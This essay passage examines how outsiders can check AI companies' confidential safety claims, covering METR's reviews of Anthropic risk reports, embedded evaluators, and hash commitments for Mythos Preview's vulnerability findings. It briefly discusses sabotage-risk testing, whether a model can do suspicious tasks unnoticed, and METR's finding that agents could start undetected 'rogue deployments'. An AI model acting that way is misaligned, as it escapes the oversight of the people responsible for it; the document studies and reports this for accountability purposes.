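METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response to many of METR's objections.

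### Reviewing the same report twice

METR handled this differently in early 2026, when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It received an unredacted draft on 11 February and asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points. It sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version and recommended reading the review of the original (METR, 2026). The revision had led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones.

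Publishing both reviews shows readers how good Anthropic's reasoning was before an outsider criticized it. This is useful because most of a company's claims never get such a review.

METR had slightly more to criticize in the new report's five redactions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Both are minor objections that only someone with the full text could have made.

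Some private information gave METR new reason for concern. Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

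METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several supporting claims were weak, and said it was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

### The survey of 16 employees

In May 2026, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's case for the same model. In a risk report dated February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to do everything AI research requires. Anthropic said it understood AI research better than any other field, so it used the model's ability in AI research as an early sign of what the model could do elsewhere.

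Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of how well models work on their own, so those tests could no longer show this. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

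On 6 March, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a confidential supplement. It included an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI research was accelerating, and the list of survey questions. This material let METR judge the survey itself as well as Anthropic's summary of it.

The biggest problem was the answer options. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest probability that staff could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A researcher who put the chance at 40% would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if all 16 had put it at 40%, which is not very low, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

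The survey's wording may also have influenced the staff's answers. Anthropic told them at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling ASL-4 "out or in". ASL-4 is a level of danger that calls for stronger safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can make such judgments accurately, because its own experiments had shown that programmers misjudge how AI affects their work.

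Sixteen is also a small sample. Even if one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

Five of the 16 had initially given a more worrying answer. Three said the model was likely to meet the threshold within three months, and two said it already could. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card for Opus 4.6. It had contacted the five to clarify their answers, and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

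Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The company thought this person had clearly been answering something different, and counted the missing answer as a no. METR objected that the published sentence was inaccurate. The correct result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one did not answer directly.

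METR also found that Anthropic's argument would have been incomplete even with a perfect survey. Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate research, but research could speed up enormously without full automation. For example, AI might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also had not explicitly argued that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, although METR thought this was likely.

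METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report. It accepted the claim because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of research, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field in the months since its release. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient.

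This is the clearest case among METR's reviews of a confidential check correcting a claim. Anthropic had published a specific statement, and the fact that made it wrong was in private correspondence. A careful reader of the system card could have learned that five people had changed or clarified their answers, but not that one had never answered directly. METR then published the correct count, which anyone can understand and reveals nothing useful to a rival. In the 2025 review, Anthropic had also corrected an arguably more important answer about its training, but that answer had always been confidential, so the public had never relied on it.

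METR again published two reviews, one of the original report and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The miscount appears in an appendix of the updated version.

The correction still depended on Anthropic's honesty, since METR learned about the missing answer from the company. If Anthropic had written that all five had changed their minds, METR would have had little chance of noticing. The correction also barely changed the result, since 15 out of 15 is about as reassuring as 16 out of 16. The limited choice of answers weakened Anthropic's argument far more.

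METR's reasons for accepting the conclusion were also largely public. By May, people had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and anyone could see that it had not automated science. The public cannot make that observation about a model that only a company's staff have used. Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that its review did not apply to that model.

### Four companies at once

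In the same month, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's reviews for Anthropic had started from Anthropic's argument, but in this report METR set out to assess for itself the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside an AI company.

The companies first had to agree on terms with METR. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the negotiations, says the companies let METR review non-public information about what their models could do and how the companies controlled them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's posts, collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve the disclosure of non-public evidence.

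The main finding, as summarized in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing. Of METR's findings up to then, this is the closest to an arbiter confirming a warning, and METR had seen evidence from four competing companies.

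Readers can't judge how strong the finding is from the published evidence alone, because a company may have approved its milder evidence for publication and withheld the worst. But a conclusion that draws on evidence from four companies is probably harder to suppress, since each company controls only its own evidence. The Hugging Face break-in happened two months later. People had started the agents involved, so the break-in was not quite what METR had described, but it made METR's warning look much less theoretical.

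### Who can influence the reviewer

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them. The nonprofit still depends on these companies, because it can't do much of its work evaluating the newest models if they stop letting it in.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It promises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors who want to be hired again may still be reluctant to displease it.

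Companies have also generally chosen their own reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and help choose its board, offers a partial alternative. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not, and he thought it should at least do so next time. METR did review part of that report, but a reviewer chosen by the trust would have been a little more independent of Anthropic's managers.

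Both companies could also control what METR published.

| METR's work | The company's power over the text | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Review and approval | Checklist details, long extracts of the model's reasoning, context about an interim report |
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Review before publication | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Details in one minor issue, which METR reworded |
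| Automated research, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |

When readers asked about the redactions in METR's GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR said that none of them affected its main conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, as they already do on the confidential evidence.

OpenAI reviews assessors' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. The accuracy review gives it broader power over what they publish, because an assessor and a company can disagree about the facts. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require written approval before publication and treat the contract's terms as confidential, but one excerpt lifts confidentiality from most information after two years, except for trade secrets.

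Anthropic's veto was more worrying in principle, since it could have blocked the May review altogether. But Anthropic had agreed that METR could tell people throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a review.

Anthropic didn't use its veto in May and continued to give METR access. METR also criticized the August report, and Anthropic then let METR study internal data for the November report. This is good evidence that a reviewer can publish unwelcome findings about Anthropic without losing access. It is much weaker evidence about other companies, because those that expect to do badly can avoid inviting reviewers.

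A company that gives a reviewer confidential access also risks a leak, as happened to Kaminsky when Ptacek's firm revealed his secret. METR (2026) reports that, as a precaution, only researchers working on an evaluation can see what an unreleased model writes, and staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Restricting access leaves fewer colleagues to catch the reviewers' mistakes, though during the 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR was eventually able to share the material with the rest of its core staff.

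### Evaluators inside the companies

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic's employees. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, both companies and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

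The case for embedding evaluators is that problems can start long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound. An evaluator who is there from the beginning can observe development directly, while one who arrives at the end can only ask what happened earlier, as METR did with its checklist.

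Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic's fees, but it has an obvious commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

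METR has no such business with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks. The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It said evaluators could see this material and share "reasoned conclusions" about it, which is almost exactly what Taylor proposed.

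In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that METR's six-person team could not audit a company like Anthropic. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The choice of what to examine matters a great deal for a team this small, so readers should want to know what it did not examine.

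OpenAI's arrangements began less smoothly. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But METR relies on employees who will talk to it to check a company's answers, and Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

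On 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought all four were good choices but that the access fell short of what Altman had promised. Assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run but can't investigate other runs.

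Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and has published the terms under which it can report its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but OpenAI can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

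These terms have an important advantage over a general veto, because they let the public learn that a company has refused. But they still leave OpenAI considerable control, since an employee's warning may be the only evidence of a problem that Apollo can't reproduce. Readers might then learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

Goodfire, by contrast, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

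OpenAI says the first assessments will concentrate on alignment and safeguards. They may reveal a good deal about whether its models behave as intended, but they probably won't show whether OpenAI's private evidence supports its target of an automated researcher by March 2028.

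## Sealing a claim now and opening it later

A speaker who isn't ready to show her reasons to anyone, even in confidence, can still arrange to prove later that she had them. She can do this with a hash commitment, which takes four steps:

1. She writes the document, such as a forecast for AGI with the technical argument behind it.
2. She adds a long random string to the file.
3. She runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code, and publishes the code.
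4. When the secret no longer matters, she publishes the file. Anyone can then run the same function on it and see whether the code matches.

With a good hash function, such as SHA-3, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code, or to make two files with the same code. If the speaker could make two such files, she could cheat by sealing "AGI by 2030" and "no AGI by 2030" under one code and opening whichever turned out to be right.

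The random string matters most when the secret is short. If the file contained only a year between 2027 and 2076, a reader could hash all 50 possibilities in less than a second and see which one matched. Adding a random 128-bit string gives each year about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible versions, far too many to search.

A matching code proves that the text existed by the time the code was published. It does not show whether the text is true or important, or whether the speaker also sealed texts that contradict it. A forecaster could seal ten files, each naming a different year from 2027 to 2036, and open only the one whose year turned out to be right.

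### Fifteen hashes

Anthropic used this method on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available because of its hacking abilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99% of them were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not safely describe them, just as Kaminsky could not safely describe the one flaw he was withholding in 2008. Anthropic admitted that withholding the details made some of its claims "difficult to verify".

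To hold itself accountable, Anthropic's post included 15 SHA-3 hashes of reports and attack programs that the company said it already had. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. It had last updated its policy for such reports, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), a month before the post.

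None of the 15 sealed files is empty, although a footnote in the post says they "could be empty". Under the version of SHA-3 that Anthropic used, an empty file always produces the same code, which begins with 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 published codes begins that way. But a file of meaningless text would look just as convincing as a working attack until somebody opened it.

Fifteen documents also can't support a claim about thousands of flaws, so Anthropic relied on a sample for that. Its contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

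### What the critics questioned

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated from just 198 reviews. How Anthropic chose the reports matters more than how many it chose. If it had picked the 198 at random, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between about 85% and 93%. But its policy was to send the most severe findings to human reviewers, so the sample may not have resembled the thousands of reports that nobody had checked.

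Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticized Anthropic for leaving out false-positive rates, which show how often a tool reports a flaw that isn't there. The omission was serious because agreement about severity doesn't show how many reports the contractors rejected. The post said that an automatic tool could confirm one common type of flaw almost perfectly, and that the team had not yet seen a false positive of that type in a heavily tested video program. It acknowledged that the team had no equally reliable check for errors of logic.

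Anthropic has since published much more. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), outside security firms engaged by the company had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% of them. The confirmed findings include already-reported flaws and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review and warned that they might include false positives.

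The dashboard also compares severity ratings for 1,868 findings. The firms agreed exactly with Claude on 88.0% and were within one level on 97.9%, so the April percentages held up in a sample more than nine times as large. But agreement was weaker in the most severe category.

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firms gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
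| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |

The firms raised a few lower ratings to critical, which brought their total to 189, compared with Claude's 302. A reader who applied the 89% to the claim about critical flaws would therefore have trusted that claim too much.

Maintainers judged Claude's findings more harshly than the firms did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see. That may explain much of the gap, but a maintainer's rating is usually the better guide to how much a flaw matters in practice.

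### Testing the model instead

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could test Claude Mythos Preview itself, so it did not need the sealed files. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. AISI also ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

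The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI also tested only what the model could do and did not check how many flaws Anthropic had found. The test is still better evidence than the hashes were in April, because a government body had watched the model work.

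The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that Anthropic's formal report on the model gave no baseline for comparison, and that no organization with early access had confirmed a specific finding. Those organizations belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model to secure important software. They were well placed to check the claims against their own code, but the programme's rules at first stopped them from sharing their findings outside it. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed the rules in May.

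Some of them then described their experience. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence, including Mozilla's judgement that the model was as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) on tests that mostly measure how well a model can exploit flaws. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might also have found many of the flaws with the same spending.

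Mythos Preview reported five flaws to the maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Only one was real, and its severity was low. The maintainers had already used several other AI tools on the code, and those tools had apparently left little to find.

Opening every sealed document would show that Mythos Preview found the flaws, but it would not rule out that an older model could have found them too.

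### Were the files opened on time?

In mid-July the April post still showed all of its hashes, which was not late, because even if Anthropic had reported every flaw on the day of the post, the 135 days would have run until 20 August. It is unclear whether Anthropic opened the documents by their deadlines. Outsiders can't work out the deadline for most of the hashes, because the post does not give the dates when Anthropic reported the flaws to maintainers. Some flaws that Anthropic has since named look like ones it described in general terms in April, but only the sealed documents could prove that they are the same.

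By then Anthropic was using hashes on a much larger scale. In May it opened a public ledger, which now has a hash for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects as of 22 May. Anthropic says that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and that maintainers had patched 629 flaws. The ledger had 7,349 hashes at that point.

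Anthropic has opened some of these. Its findings had received 230 entries in the main international catalogue of software flaws, and it had publicly listed 95 of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that readers can check an opened finding by downloading the sealed document, computing its hash and comparing the result with the ledger. The listed contents of each document do not include a random string, but they do include a technical description and steps for reproducing the flaw, so guessing the exact text would be nearly impossible.

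Anthropic's punctuality is harder to defend. In June the security company VulnCheck noted that 168 findings would reach their 90-day deadline within about a month, which it said would show whether the ledger was "a genuine commitment or just a footnote". Anthropic did not update the ledger until late August. By then the last of those deadlines had passed, even with 45 extra days, so any of the 168 that Anthropic first opened in that update were late unless it had agreed extensions with the maintainers. VulnCheck's Garrity found that the reveal dates in the ledger did not match when the public could first see the details.

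Anthropic notes that the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can't verify that a hash existed before it was public, so a sceptical reader should date the claim from the hash's first public appearance. Anyone who wants to rely on a sealed claim should therefore save a copy of the hash, or check that an independent archive has one.

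The hashes in the ledger also shouldn't be counted as separate discoveries, because two reports of the same flaw have different text and therefore different hashes. While both reports are sealed, an outsider can't tell that they overlap. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates of others it had found.

Anthropic keeps withdrawn hashes on the ledger and marks them as withdrawn, which allowed Garrity to compare them with fixed findings. In late August he counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and 202 fixed ones, which made him doubt the 91.4% confirmation rate that Anthropic claimed at the time. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because fixes take months and Anthropic also withdraws a hash when it only edits a report and seals the new version.

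### Sealing a forecast

Anthropic can promise to publish its reports on software flaws within months because maintainers can patch them. An insight into how to build AI can't be patched, and the person withholding it can't know when somebody else will publish it. Even the timing of software patches can surprise people. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

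A forecaster could instead choose a fixed opening date. She might seal her argument in 2026 and promise to open it on 1 January 2032, whatever has happened by then. She should usually publish the forecast itself straight away, so that others can score it, and seal only the reasons.

When she opens them, readers will learn that she already had her argument in 2026. They can also see whether she was right for the reasons she had or only lucky. If she expected techniques X and Y to produce AGI by 2031 and AGI arrived that year by some other route, her forecast would score well but her secret argument would have been wrong. Knowing this could help listeners decide how much to trust her next warning, but they would learn it too late to help them judge the first.

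In 2026 the hash by itself should hardly change anyone's mind. Making one takes almost no effort, whether the argument behind it is weak or strong. Either person can also refuse to open the file later and say that the contents are still too dangerous. Sometimes this will be true, and someone who promised to open it on a fixed date will then have to break that promise or do harm. A cautious speaker would choose a distant date, which makes the seal even less useful to people who need to act soon.

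She can make the ten-file trick harder by keeping all her hashes on one public list and opening every file on the same day. A reader who sees ten hashes and one opened forecast should ask about the other nine. This works only if she seals everything under her own name, since nobody can connect her to a hash she published anonymously.

She could put each part of her argument in its own file with its own random string. If a rival published technique X in 2028, she could open the file about X and leave the one about Y sealed. She could also seal a few predictions about the next year's AI systems and open those early. Sealing them would avoid giving rivals a hint in advance, which is a risk of publishing bold predictions.

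A seal that must last many years also depends on the hash function staying secure. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found small improvements to attacks on SHA-1, an older hash function that cryptographers already advise against. It reported no improved attacks on SHA-3. A forecaster worried about this can publish codes from two unrelated functions, so that a forger would need a second file matching both.

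Judging the file may take a long time after it is opened. Mythos Preview took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of a common encryption method, and two researchers at Anthropic then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. That was a mathematical result with a definite answer, and experts might argue for much longer about whether an old argument for short timelines was good.

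### Leaving the document with someone else

A speaker who might be tempted to keep an embarrassing file sealed can give a copy to a third party, such as a law firm or a nonprofit, with instructions to publish it on a set date. This makes it more likely that the file will be opened. If she has also published the file's hash, the holder can't change the text without someone noticing. The holder doesn't have to read the file, and if they don't, the deposit is no evidence of its quality.

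A holder who reads the file and reports on its argument becomes an arbiter like Carol, and needs her expertise and independence. I think there is a useful role between storing the file and judging its argument. A holder with no knowledge of AI could confirm that the file contains a dated forecast with an argument for it, and that the speaker has deposited no other version there. This would address the footnote's concern about empty files and make the ten-file trick harder, without requiring the holder to decide whether techniques X and Y could produce AGI.

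Any holder who can read the document can leak it, as happened with Kaminsky's secret. The speaker can reduce this risk by encrypting the document and giving the key to a different holder, so that neither can read it alone. But if either holder loses their part or goes out of business, the document may be impossible to open unless the speaker has kept a copy.

The same method would suit the redacted reports that AI companies already publish. A company that published a hash of the full version alongside the redacted one could later prove that it hadn't rewritten the missing passages. If it hashed each passage separately, it could reveal them one at a time as they stopped being sensitive. Hashes would have been easy to add to METR's November report on Anthropic, whose most informative evidence readers still can't see.

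### Proving something without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Alice wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the colours differ. He holds one ball in each hand, puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them.

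If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend is almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Cryptographers can build similar proofs for any statement that a computer program can check. In principle, Anthropic could have proved in April that a sealed file contained an input that broke into a particular program, without revealing the input. That would have been much stronger evidence than a hash, which doesn't show whether the file contains an attack or nonsense. But producing such a proof usually takes far more computation than running the program, and an operating system or a web browser is very large.

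An AI company could use the technique to prove that a sealed model had reached a certain score on a public test, without releasing the model. It could publish a hash of the model, run the test and prove that the score came from that model. Outsiders would then not have to rely on METR or Anthropic to check the scores of the unreleased models that METR analysed. They still would not know whether the company had trained the model on the test questions, unless it also sealed its training data and proved that the model had not been trained on them, which would take far more computation.

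This method cannot prove a timeline forecast, because no program can take a description of techniques X and Y and work out whether they will lead to AGI by 2031. The speaker could prove a narrower claim, such as that her hidden technique trains a small model to a given score with a hundredth of the usual computation. If the technique also worked for large models, this would be a good reason to expect AGI sooner. But every rival would also learn from the proof that such a technique exists, and for some ideas that may be the most valuable part of the secret.
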